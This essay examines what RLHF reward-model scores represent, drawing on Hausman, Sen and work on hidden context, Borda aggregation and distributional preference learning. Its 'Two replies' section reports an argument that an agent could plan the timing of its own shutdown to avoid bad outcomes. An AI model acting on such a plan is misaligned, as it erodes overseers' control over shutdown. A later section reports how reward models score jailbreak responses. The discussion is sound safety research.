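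Reward models are still commonly trained with the Bradley–Terry objective. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the most common objective for these models, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) presents it as the standard recipe. But the labels may now come from human annotators, from a language model with a carefully written prompt, or from both. If a language model supplies them, there is no annotator whose preferences the scores could represent, although the scores may still reflect what whoever wrote the prompt wanted.

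### How the scores fit Hausman's axioms

Three of Hausman's five axioms hold for the scores by construction. Any two numbers can be compared, so the ranking is complete. If one number is greater than a second, and the second is greater than a third, then the first is greater than the third, so the ranking is transitive. It is also context independent, because the reward model scores each response without any information about the alternatives. The ranking is also stable once training ends.

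None of this is evidence that the annotators' own rankings satisfy the axioms. Suppose they all chose like Guala's car buyer, always taking X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Each option wins one comparison and loses one, so the best-fitting reward model gives all three the same score and predicts that annotators will split evenly on every pair, when they would actually all choose the same option.

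Some newer reward models compare two responses side by side instead of scoring each one separately. *IRPM* (2026) discusses generative reward models of this kind, whose judgment of a response can depend on the response it is compared with. Engineers still need one number per response to train the language model, and the simplest way to get it is to compare every response with every other. With 16 responses to a prompt, that takes 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 comparisons.

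Choice determination becomes a matter of probability. On Hausman's axiom, Nora never knowingly picks one response when she prefers another. On the Bradley–Terry formula, she picks a response that scores 1.1 points lower a quarter of the time. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain the more general assumption behind this, called Boltzmann rationality, on which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(*βU*), where *U* is its expected utility. For two options whose utilities differ by 1, the better one has these chances:

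| *β* | Chance of choosing the better option |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 5 | 99% |

As *β* grows, the choices approach Hausman's axiom.

The size of a score difference matters in a reward model, unlike in a utility function that only represents a ranking. It measures how consistently annotators choose one response over another, not how strongly they prefer it. Suppose two responses are identical except that one has a typo. Everybody mildly prefers the clean one, so everybody chooses it, and the loss keeps falling as the scores move further apart. Engineers have to add a penalty on large scores to keep the difference finite. Two very different essays that split the annotators evenly would get equal scores, even if all the annotators strongly preferred the one they chose.

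### An annotator who misses a bug

On Hausman's reading, what the scores represent depends on what the annotators believed. Suppose a user asks for a program that counts the days between two dates. Response *i* is tidy and has a confident explanation, but it miscounts in leap years. Response *j* is clumsy but correct. Nora, an annotator, thinks both programs work and picks *i* because it is easier to read.

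An annotator who chooses a faulty program *i* over a working program *j* because she missed the bug has, like Tony with the pizzerias, chosen on a false belief. Her total ranking puts any working program above any broken one. If 70 percent of annotators miss the bug and choose *i*, while the rest choose *j*, the fitted score of *i* is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher, although all of them would rather have a program that works. The engineers then train the language model to write more code that looks correct. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* similarly warns that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

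An engineer would need to know both Nora's beliefs and her constraints to interpret her choice correctly. If she had three minutes and couldn't run the code, her choice shows which program looked better on a short reading. The engineer could change both her beliefs and her constraints by giving her the results of a leap-year test, and her choice would then be better evidence of her ranking.

On Thoma's account, Nora chose between two programs that appear to work, and nothing went wrong. This may describe Nora fairly, but it doesn't help the engineer, because the reward model gives the higher score to the text of the faulty program, which users will have to run.

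### What kind of ranking is it?

For Sen, a reward model's scores are at most a choice ranking. They summarize what annotators picked, and we need further evidence to say what the annotators wanted, what they judged to be right, or what would benefit anyone.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make much the same distinction when they say that a preference can be a disposition to choose, a liking or an all-things-considered judgment. In one example, a company asks users whether they would personally enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers may be good evidence about their immediate welfare, but they are poor evidence about whether the company should offer the model, because nobody asked the users to consider the law or the authors.

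An engineer can therefore repeat the mistake Sen found in economics by observing that annotators chose *i*, saying that people prefer *i*, and concluding that users will be better off with *i*. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* warns that the field implicitly treats costs, rewards and preferences as interchangeable when they are not. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people have preferences at several levels and over different periods, and that it is unclear which should count as authoritative.

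Hausman would agree that the engineer's last step doesn't follow. He would insist only that an engineer who is right about the annotators' beliefs and constraints can call what the engineer has found their preferences.

### Following a guideline she disagrees with

Annotators usually work under written instructions. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) includes a set based on those given to the human annotators of a well-known dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Under these instructions, annotators should prefer concise answers to practical questions, and the AI "shouldn't just fill time with irrelevant chatter".

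Suppose Nora disagrees. She thinks many people who write to a chatbot are lonely and that a friendly aside does them good, but she follows the instructions when she compares a short response with a chatty one.

| Question | Nora's answer |
|---|---|
| Which would you rather get yourself? | chatty |
| Which would do this user more good? | chatty |
| Which fits the instructions better? | short |
| Which did you pick? | short |

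The short response gets the higher score. If Nora follows the instructions only because she would otherwise lose her job, she is acting in her own interest. But if nobody checks her work and she follows them anyway, she is like the employees Sen described, who work properly without supervision. The company's goal of shorter answers guides her choice although she doesn't share it, so she seems to be acting on someone else's goal.

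Pettit would reply that Nora has a goal of her own, to do her job properly. That is plausible, and it fits her better here than in the garden, since she agreed to do the job. But an engineer who adds this goal to his description of Nora still can't conclude that she wants chatbots to be brief.

Hausman can say that Nora's total ranking puts picking the short response first, but that is a ranking of things she can do at work. The reward model ranks the responses themselves, and Nora would say she'd rather users received the chatty one. Her ranking of actions and her ranking of responses can both be total, meaning that each reflects everything she finds relevant, because they rank different alternatives. So even an engineer who knows all of Nora's beliefs and constraints would be wrong to treat the reward model's scores as her total ranking of responses.

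Whether this is a defect depends on why the company hired her. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that annotators' judgments can have:

- Extension: annotators extend the designers' own judgments about what the outputs should be.
- Evidence: annotators provide independent evidence about moral, social or other facts.
- Authority: annotators' judgments have an authority of their own.

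If Nora's role is to extend the designers' judgments, she did what they needed. If they wanted evidence about what helps lonely users, the instructions kept her from giving it. And if annotators are supposed to have authority over how a chatbot behaves, she should not have had to set her own view aside.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that annotators typically make "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments about how well a response meets some standard, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, rather than reporting what they would prefer as users. A judge at a dog show can pick the best poodle without liking poodles. These judgments add a kind of ranking to the ones Sen listed, because when Nora judges that the short response fits the instructions better, she is neither making a moral judgment nor reporting what she wants.

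The description is right about much of the work, but instructions rarely settle every comparison. The instructions that Siththaranjan and colleagues print also tell the annotator to use her "overall judgement". When two responses are equally concise and accurate, Nora has to choose on some other basis, which may be her own taste. The data would then mix her judgments about the company's standard with her own preferences.

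### Sixty percent taste, forty percent rule

We can work out what happens to the scores when annotators choose on different grounds. Suppose a user asks for a funny birthday toast, and there are three responses:

- *a* is very funny but mocks the person's weight.
- *b* is kind and a little dull.
- *c* declines to write a toast.

In 60 percent of comparisons, annotators follow their taste and rank the responses *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *c*. In the other 40 percent, they follow a rule against mocking people's appearance and rank them *b* ≻ *c* ≻ *a*. The company samples every pair equally often.

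Annotators then choose *a* over *b* 60 percent of the time, *a* over *c* 60 percent of the time, and *b* over *c* every time. Adding up each response's share of wins gives:

- *a*: 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2
- *b*: 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4
- *c*: 0.4 + 0 = 0.4

The reward model gives the highest score to *b*, although annotators choose *a* over *b* in 60 percent of comparisons. If we set the score of *c* to 0, the best fit is about 1.24 for *a* and 1.55 for *b*. The formula then predicts the following choices:

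| Choice | Observed | Predicted from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| *a* over *b* | 60% | 42% |
| *a* over *c* | 60% | 78% |
| *b* over *c* | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong, but they add up correctly. For *a*, for example, 0.42 + 0.78 = 1.2, which is its actual total.

Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects the annotators' choices but isn't available to the reward model "hidden context". In the toast example, this is whether an annotator was following taste or the rule. They prove that the fitted scores always rank responses by average share of wins, as in the toast example, assuming unlimited data, equally sampled pairs and a model flexible enough to give each response any score.

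The simplest case to prove is the one without a penalty on large scores. At the best fit, each response's predicted wins must equal its actual wins, since otherwise changing its score would improve the fit. If *b* had more actual wins than *a* but a score no higher, the formula would give *a* at least as good a chance as *b* against every other response, and at least an even chance against *b*. So *a* would have at least as many predicted wins as *b*, and therefore at least as many actual wins, which is a contradiction.

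Ranking options in this way is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. With three candidates, each voter gives two points to her first choice, one to her second and none to her last. If 60 voters rank the toasts by taste and 40 by the rule, *a* gets 60 × 2 = 120 points, *b* gets 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140, and *c* gets 40. A candidate who beats every other head-to-head, as *a* does, is called a Condorcet winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can fail to elect a Condorcet winner, and that reward models inherit this feature.

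This may not be bad here, since many people would be glad that the chatbot doesn't mock anyone's weight. But *b* scored higher than *a* because *c* was among the options and *b* beat it every time, not because anybody decided that the rule should outweigh taste. If the company had compared only *a* and *b*, *a* would have scored higher. So although the finished reward model scores each response separately, the order of *a* and *b* depended on what else was in the training data.

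The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose everyone who follows taste pretends to like *c* better than *b*. The totals become 1.2 for *a*, 0.8 for *b* and 1.0 for *c*, so *a* comes first. These annotators choose *c* over *b*, though they prefer *b*, because they care about how the chatbot will behave later. Again, their choices reflect a ranking of the actions open to them, not of the responses in front of them.

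The scores rank the toasts *b* ≻ *a* ≻ *c*. Nobody in the example has that ranking, whether by taste or by the rule. If the 60 and 40 percent are two groups of people, Hausman would say there are two total rankings and the reward model represents neither. If they are the same people, who follow their taste on some occasions and the rule on others, their preferences aren't stable enough for a single total ranking. The data are the same in both cases. Sen's description of the scores as a choice ranking also needs to be qualified, because no individual's choices would fit this ranking and it doesn't match the majority's choice between *a* and *b*.

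### Would the scores at least show what helps people most?

Even if every annotator meets Hersch's conditions, so that each annotator's choices are good evidence of their own welfare, the scores can be misleading about the welfare of the group as a whole.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Its makers ask the students whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of the students come from richer families and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1 to each. The other 20 percent can't afford college without the grant, and the information is worth 20 to each. On average, showing it is worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 per student. But a response that includes it loses 80 percent of comparisons with one that leaves it out, so its score is ln(0.8/0.2)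 ≈ 1.39 lower.

Fitting the scores differently would not reliably fix this, because Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone. Suppose leaving something out of a response is worth 0 to every user. If including it is worth 3 to half the users and −1 to the other half, the average is 1. If including it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, the average is −1. Users split evenly in both cases, so engineers with only these comparisons would have to include it in both or in neither.

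If hidden context makes each response's utility vary around its average in the same way, independently of the others, the scores do rank the responses by average utility, given a mild further condition. Identical, independent variation may be a reasonable assumption about random slips, but it is false of the grant, which matters enormously to a minority and hardly at all to everyone else.

### The case against preferences as the target

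Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should not aim to satisfy preferences at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues published the final version of their argument in the journal *Philosophical Studies* in November 2024. They call the view they oppose "preferentist" and divide it into four claims:

1. People's behaviour is roughly what we would expect if they were maximizing the satisfaction of their preferences.
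2. Rational agents maximize expected utility, and designers should build AI systems to do so.
3. An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as it can.
4. An AI system that serves many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute the first claim, arguing that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. To predict how someone's preferences extend to new options in ways she would endorse, we need to know why she has them. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates her options by several standards, weighs the standards against each other as far as she can, and then decides.

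Hausman is likely to welcome this, because he also wants economists to study how people form preferences. The first stage contains something like Sen's separate rankings, and the second produces something like a total ranking if the person can complete it. But she may be unable to rank some options. One of their examples is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom.

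A reward model can't represent a gap in a ranking. If annotators who can't compare two responses pick at random, the model gives the responses equal scores, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. An engineer could test for the difference, as in the example of Omar's biscuit, by slightly improving one response and checking whether nearly all the annotators now choose it, which would suggest they had been indifferent.

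Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single score can be adequate in narrow contexts such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving math homework, where people know how to weigh quality against cost or time against comfort. This resembles Hausman's view that his axioms fit a choice among a few cars much better than a whole life. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to relying on such scores in an assistant that helps someone with everything. Judgments about how well one response follows an instruction are unlikely to show what is good for that person across different situations and over many years.

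They therefore propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. For a general assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant, who respects the user's values, doesn't pretend to know which of two incomparable options is better, and may refuse to harm others. They think RLHF already works partly this way, because a machine can learn to approximate standards such as harmlessness from the annotators' choices.

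This explains Nora's choice of the short response better than the claim that the scores represent her preferences. But a standard doesn't remove the problem of combining judgments, because annotators can disagree about what counts as harmless, and the fitted scores will still follow the Borda count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that if most annotators don't notice certain forms of discrimination, a system trained on their judgments will almost certainly cause harm. They suggest giving more weight to the people the harm would affect most.

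### Two replies

When Tan Zhi-Xuan, posting as xuan, announced the paper online, Jeremy Gillen objected to its treatment of the second claim. The paper suggests building AI systems with deliberate gaps in their preferences between situations, so that they don't manipulate their users to get easier instructions. The idea builds on Elliott Thornley's work on systems that neither seek nor resist being switched off.

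Gillen replied with an example. An agent has a 90 percent chance of good luck and a 10 percent chance of bad luck. It prefers the lucky result to the unlucky one but can't compare either with shutting down, and by default it shuts down half the time. It could instead plan to shut down whenever it is unlucky, and 44.4 percent of the time when it is lucky:

| | Lucky result | Unlucky result | Shutdown |
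|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Planned | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The chance of a shutdown is the same, but the agent never gets the unlucky result. So it has a reason to control when it shuts down, despite the gaps in its preferences. Zhi-Xuan replied that Thornley himself seems to discuss such cases and acknowledge them as a limitation. This is a serious problem for the proposal about gaps, but it doesn't affect what the paper says about annotators. Gillen wrote that the arguments he had looked at in the rest of the paper seemed strong.

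Cameron Pattison defends RLHF against critics who think it lacks a moral foundation. Pattison's draft *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment* (2025) compares RLHF with "non-ideal" theories of justice, which try to reduce particular injustices without first describing a perfectly just society. Engineers similarly improve a chatbot by comparing responses, reducing harms and revising their policies. In a later article in *Philosophy & Technology*, Pattison argues that the supposed defects of preference-based methods, such as their lack of fixed principles and continual updating, are strengths when people disagree about values.

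This is a good reason to think that engineers can improve a chatbot without a complete moral theory. We can tell that removing the insult from a toast makes it kinder, even if we don't know what the ideal toast would be. But someone still has to judge whether the new version is better. If the engineers rely on the scores, they will judge the faulty date program better than the correct one, and leaving out the Pell Grant better than mentioning it.

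## Can training data separate the motives behind a choice?

An annotator may pick a response because she missed a bug, because she followed an instruction she dislikes, or because it made her laugh. In each case, the company records only that one response beat another. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that collecting more of her choices would not be enough to work out her motives without further assumptions.

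They describe a person by what she wants and how she chooses. Her reward function *R* represents what she wants by giving a number to every action in every situation. Her planner *p* turns a reward function into behaviour, so it includes her skill, biases and mistakes. Her policy *π* is what she would do in every situation. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits her if *p*(*R*) = *π*. Their first theorem is that for every policy *π* and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = *π*.

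The proof is one line: let *p* be the planner that ignores *R* and always produces *π*. The theorem assumes that the observer knows everything the person would do, so it still holds if he watches her for longer.

Suppose he knows that Nora leaves the sunny corner of the garden to Omar. At least four descriptions fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| leave ≻ plant | She does what she wants most. |
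| plant ≻ leave | She follows a rule against taking spots that Omar has plans for. |
| plant ≻ leave | She does what she wants least. |
| plant ∼ leave | She acts out of habit. |

The first row is close to how Hausman would describe her, and the second is Sen's description. The last two are silly, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest description won't exclude them. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any program for a sensible pair already contains enough information to compute *π*, and a few more lines turn *π* into a silly pair, such as one in which the planner always produces *π* and she wants nothing. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes only a few lines. They give good reasons, though not a proof, to think that the sensible description is more complicated than the silly ones,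 since it has to include the size of every human bias.

Reward models have the same problem. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, annotators usually choose the response with the higher score. If we multiplied all the scores by −1 and assumed that annotators usually choose the response with the lower score, we would predict the same choices. Engineers rule out this reversed interpretation by assumption, which is uncontroversial.

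### Which assumptions help?

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative". The usual one is that people choose what they want, apart from random slips. This fails when people repeat the same mistake, as the annotators did with leap years. Engineers can instead assume a particular bias, such as impatience, and estimate its size together with the person's goals. They can also study how people choose in tasks where their goals are known, then assume people choose the same way elsewhere.

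Hausman's axiom of choice determination can play this role too. If Nora never knowingly picks one option when she prefers another, and we know what she believes about her options, we can infer from her choice that she doesn't prefer planting the tree. But we can't infer from it how much of her ranking comes from the rule and how much from what she would like to see in the corner.

In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and stays in for the last bet. She may want to win his money and think her cards are better, or she may want him to win because she hopes to flatter him, and think his cards are better. Her choice fits either of these opposite goals when combined with a different belief. We could tell them apart if we could see whether she worked out the odds from the cards or judged Bob's hand from his confident manner.

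It would be easier to ask her. Her answer is also behaviour, so we would have to assume that she is trying to tell the truth and knows her own motives. These assumptions are much weaker than the assumption that everybody always chooses what is best for them, but experiments on annotators show that even these weaker assumptions can fail.

### Does the question matter?

Engineers usually ask annotators either which of two things they prefer or which is better. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether the question's wording changes what a reward model learns. Their subjects compared short clips of a delivery vehicle moving on a grid. The vehicle lost 1 point for each move, gained 1 for a coin and gained 50 for reaching the goal. The researchers taught all the subjects these point values beforehand.

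Suppose the vehicle starts 10 moves from the goal. In clip A it moves three squares away and picks up two coins, and in clip B it moves three squares closer. If it takes the shortest route afterwards, the scores are:

| | During the clip | After the clip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | −3 + 2 = −1 | −13 + 50 = 37 | 36 |
| Clip B | −3 | −7 + 50 = 43 | 40 |

Someone who counts only the points in the clip will think clip A is better, while someone who asks which decision was better will favor clip B.

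The researchers put one of three questions to each subject, with nine subjects per question:

- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

People who answered the question about immediate outcomes agreed more with the points in the clips than people who answered the neutral question. The effect was small but statistically significant. The question about decision-making also moved answers in the intended direction, but the effect was not statistically significant. Reward models trained on answers to either of these questions led to near-optimal driving more often than those trained on answers to the neutral one, though the researchers judged this by eye from the learning curves.

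In a follow-up with ten subjects per question, the researchers added tunnels that send the vehicle to a random place. They asked some subjects "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping the subjects would consider both the points so far and where the vehicle ends up. Instead, the answers shifted significantly towards judging the quality of the decisions. So engineers can't safely assume that people will understand a question the way the engineers intended.

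Training had a stronger effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught ten people to compare clips by their points and ten others to compare them by the quality of the decisions. Both groups' choices fit the method they were taught significantly better than untrained people's choices did. This offers a way around Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because an engineer who has taught people how to choose no longer has to guess how they do it. But reward models trained on the points group's answers performed worse than those trained on the untrained group's. On a new task after training, the people who had learned to judge decisions no longer differed from untrained people, perhaps because they were tired.

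An engineer who follows Sen would ask people to judge both immediate outcomes and decisions, and store the two sets of answers separately. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest something similar. A model can learn from judgments of outcomes that winning a lottery is better than losing, and from judgments of decisions that buying a ticket is a mistake.

Someone who follows Hausman would also want to know what the subjects expected to happen after the clip. Clip B is better only if the vehicle goes on to drive sensibly. A subject who thought the vehicle would stop at the end of the clip could choose A and still want the same thing as a subject who chose B. The engineer should record her expectations before he concludes that the two subjects value different things.

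### Asking again

People often change their answers even when the question stays the same. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people which of two chatbot responses they would prefer to receive. Ten participants judged some of the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same response in 68 percent of 75 comparisons.

Suppose each person had a stable ranking and followed it 80 percent of the time. Leaving ties aside, two judgments of the same pair would agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, which matches the observed rate. But we would also see 68 percent agreement if people always chose what they preferred and changed their minds about 32 percent of the pairs. Repeating the comparisons therefore doesn't settle whether people fail to follow a stable ranking or change what they want.

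The wording of the material can also matter. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports a survey in which only 15 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 1 to 100. The prompts included two pairs with the same meaning but different wording. The average rating differed by 17.7 points between the two wordings, although this was statistically significant for only one of the pairs. Hausman could treat this as a mistake about what the prompts mean, whereas a psychologist might say that people were making up their opinions on the spot.

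### Clicking and approving

Social media companies have far more choices to learn from than chatbot companies, because every click is a choice. In 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would do things like reply, retweet or stay on the tweet for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets Twitter picked with what users said they wanted to see.

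The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets from Twitter's ranking and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They showed the tweets in random order and asked, for each one, whether the person wanted to see tweets like it, what feelings it expressed, and how it made the person feel.

Overall, people rated the tweets from Twitter's ranking slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. Tweets from the ranking expressed much more anger, and more hostility towards the other political side. Yet Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spend more time on the site with this ranking than with the most recent tweets first.

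So a system can predict what people will click on and still show them political tweets they say they don't want. However, Milli and colleagues compared two lists of tweets and didn't check whether each person clicked on tweets she disapproved of. Their participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. What people say in a survey isn't necessarily what is good for them, or even what they want when they're tired in the evening.

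Sen's distinctions are useful here because the survey question covers only one of them. Milli and colleagues built a third list for each user from the tweets she said she wanted. It contained less anger than Twitter's list and less hostility towards the user's own side, but about as much hostility towards the other side. Someone may enjoy insults about her opponents and still think that a website shouldn't promote them. An engineer who follows Sen would ask her three things:

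- Did you want to see this tweet?
- Are you better off for having seen it?
- Should the site show it to people?

The researchers came closest to the second when they asked about feelings, but the answers were mixed. The tweets Twitter selected made people angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also happier.

An engineer who followed Hausman would ask what options the user had when she clicked. Suppose Nora sees a false claim about a prisoner and replies to correct it. She prefers correcting the claim to leaving it alone, but she would rather nobody had posted it. Twitter's system counts her reply in the tweet's favour, although she was ranking her possible responses to the tweet. The engineer also needs to know what she believed. If she spent two minutes on a long thread because the first line promised news about a release, the time she spent reflects what she expected to read, and she may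 regret having read it. The engineer could interpret her engagement much better by asking what she had hoped to find and whether she would have put the tweet in her timeline.

### The wrong menu

An engineer who is right about how people choose can still misjudge their preferences if he is wrong about which options they were choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shop that sells an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging and a cheap, dull-looking bag with more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy bag and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

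Suppose the robot initially treats her as equally likely to care about packaging or about the amount of peanuts. Whichever she cares about, the bag that suits her is worth 1 to her and the other is worth 0. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, she picks the bag that suits her 73 percent of the time. If she buys the flashy bag once, the robot raises its estimate that she cares about packaging from 50 to 73 percent, and if she buys it three times, to 95 percent. If its data showed that she had seen only one bag, the estimate would stay at 50 percent however often she bought it.

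Freedman and colleagues tested how much such errors matter with simulated people in four small grid worlds with patches of lava. A simulated person showed the robot a path, choosing the best from her menu. The robot inferred what she wanted and then planned its own path. The researchers varied how the menu that the robot assumed differed from the person's real menu, with 24 runs for each kind of error. The table gives the average loss compared with a robot that knew the real menu:

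| The robot's assumed menu | Was the best path on the person's real menu? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| leaves out some of her options | yes | 0.04 |
| adds options she didn't have | yes | −0.04 |
| does both | yes | −0.001 |
| adds options she didn't have | no | 0.23 |
| does both | no | 2.06 |

The losses are close to zero when the person could choose the best path. Freedman and colleagues prove more generally that the expected loss is zero if she would choose the same path from either menu and the two menus are as likely to be swapped as not. Every harmful error is then matched by an equally helpful one.

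In the last row, a few very large losses account for most of the average. When all of a person's options cross lava, she picks the path with slightly less of it. If the robot compares her path only with better ones, her path seems to be the worst available, and the robot infers that she likes lava. The median loss was zero for every kind of error, so most errors didn't change the robot's path enough to matter.

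These were simulations, and annotators at least have both responses on their screens, though they may not read everything. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded annotators' eye movements before they chose. In one example, about flavourings for beef patties, an annotator focused on an odd remark in the chosen response about mayonnaise being a weapon. Such recordings are good data for someone who follows Hausman because they help to show which options and details the annotator considered, but they don't show whether she liked the remark.

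### Menus that change the answer

Adding an option can also change how people compare the others, as with Nora's apples. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes a simple test for this effect, used on language models that act as judges. The model ranks A, B and C, then ranks A, B and D. If it puts A above B the first time and below B the second, changing the third option has reversed its judgment. An engineer could give human annotators the same test.

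AI systems that make choices can also be sensitive to the menu. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), researchers had a decision model called Jev assign texts to categories, then added one category to the list. On a set of banking questions, its top choice changed in 5 to 6 percent of cases when the new category was unrelated or merely similar to an existing one, and in 15 percent when it was a near copy. These results are not evidence about people, but they are a warning to companies that plan to replace annotators with models.

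One response is to build menu effects into the model. *DeepHalo* (2026) describes a model that splits an option's value into a part that doesn't depend on the menu and a part for the effect of each other option, or group of options, on the menu. For Nora, the model could give taking nothing a value of 0 and an apple a value of −1, plus 3 if there is a second apple. She then leaves a lone apple, and takes one of two because it is worth 2. This predicts her choices, but it implies that she dislikes a lone apple, when she would like to eat it and leaves it to be polite.

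Menu effects can also arise from rankings that never change. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) shows how combining two fixed rankings, one for each attribute, can reverse the order of *x* and *y* when a third option is added. The birthday toasts had the same structure, since adding the refusal to write one moved the kind toast ahead of the mocking one.

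So if annotators reverse a judgment when the menu changes, an engineer can't conclude that their values have changed. An engineer who follows Sen would ask them to rank the responses separately by taste and by the rule, then check whether those rankings stay the same when the menu changes. One who follows Hausman would record the whole menu with each choice and look for why the menu mattered, in order to distinguish the options the way the annotators do.

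### Asking for reasons

Several recent datasets include reasons as well as choices. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators mark whether each response leaks sensitive information and whether it omits something relevant. They then say which response they prefer overall on a five-point scale and explain why. For *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators highlight the passages they like and dislike and tick reasons before choosing a response.

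Such data are useful on either view. An engineer who follows Sen can keep the ticks as separate judgments, while one who follows Hausman can study how the leaks and omissions contribute to the overall choice. But neither dataset contains everything they would want. A tick for a leak doesn't show the first engineer whether the annotator would personally mind it, whether it would harm anyone or whether it is wrong. It also doesn't show the second engineer what the annotator believed about who would read the response.

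Written reasons need interpretation. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) searched annotators' explanations for keywords, so that "accurate", for example, counted towards correctness. The explanation "both are accurate, but B is friendlier" would also count towards correctness, although accuracy didn't decide the choice. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) instead used a language model to sort people's comments into common reasons for liking a response. The model can take the whole sentence into account, but engineers have to trust its interpretation.

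A more serious problem is that people may not know why they chose. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) draws on psychological research into choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that an experimenter has switched their choice. In its experiments, annotators didn't notice when the researchers swapped their preferences. Reward models trained on the resulting unreliable labels also showed no visible change in the standard measures of quality. If an annotator can mistake someone else's choice for her own, her account of her reasons may be partly invented. Engineers therefore have reason not to rely on explanations alone, whether they want separate rankings or the factors behind a single one.

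He can guard against this by testing the reasons. If Nora says she rejected a response because it leaked an address, he can remove the address and ask her to compare the two again. If she still rejects it, she probably had another reason.

### Two numbers or a range

The simplest way to keep motives apart is to train a separate reward model for each. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this with Anthropic's dataset, in which annotators had compared half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They trained one model on each half and a third on all the data, with no labels showing which criterion the annotator had used.

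They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response, and counted how often each model scored the harmful response above a safe one. They also measured how often each model agreed with annotators about which of two responses to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

| Trained on | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees about helpfulness |
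|---|---|---|
| helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The harmlessness model almost never scores the harmful response higher, but it ranks responses by helpfulness no better than chance. The model trained on both kinds of data is a compromise, and a low score alone doesn't show whether the response was unhelpful or harmful.

When a company hasn't recorded which question its annotators were answering, it can't train separate models. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible values instead of one score. In one version, each response has an average value *μ* and a spread *σ*, and the chance that an annotator chooses *a* over *b* is

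Φ((*μ*ₐ − *μ*ᵦ) / √(*σ*ₐ² + *σ*ᵦ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose *a* explains how to pick a lock, with an average of 2 and a spread of 3, and *b* politely refuses, with an average of 1 and a spread of 1. The model then expects annotators to choose *a* 62 percent of the time. The large spread indicates that they disagree about *a*, or that they were judging it by different standards.

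To measure how much is hidden, the researchers calculated what share of the variation in value the responses themselves account for. It was 89 percent for the helpfulness data and 77 percent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent for the two combined. So the method correctly detected that something was missing from the combined data. But an engineer couldn't tell from this result that the missing information was the question annotators were asked, since disagreement between annotators would produce much the same result.

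He can use the spread to be cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each response by the value it would fall below only 1 percent of the time. In the lock example, the explanation scores 2 − 2.33 × 3 ≈ −5.0 and the refusal scores 1 − 2.33 × 1 ≈ −1.3, so the refusal is chosen. In their experiment, this method reduced the rate of harmful choices from 30.5 to 20.3 percent. A version that doesn't assume a normal distribution reduced the rate from 32.1 to 13.4 percent, while agreement about helpfulness stayed at 66.2 percent.

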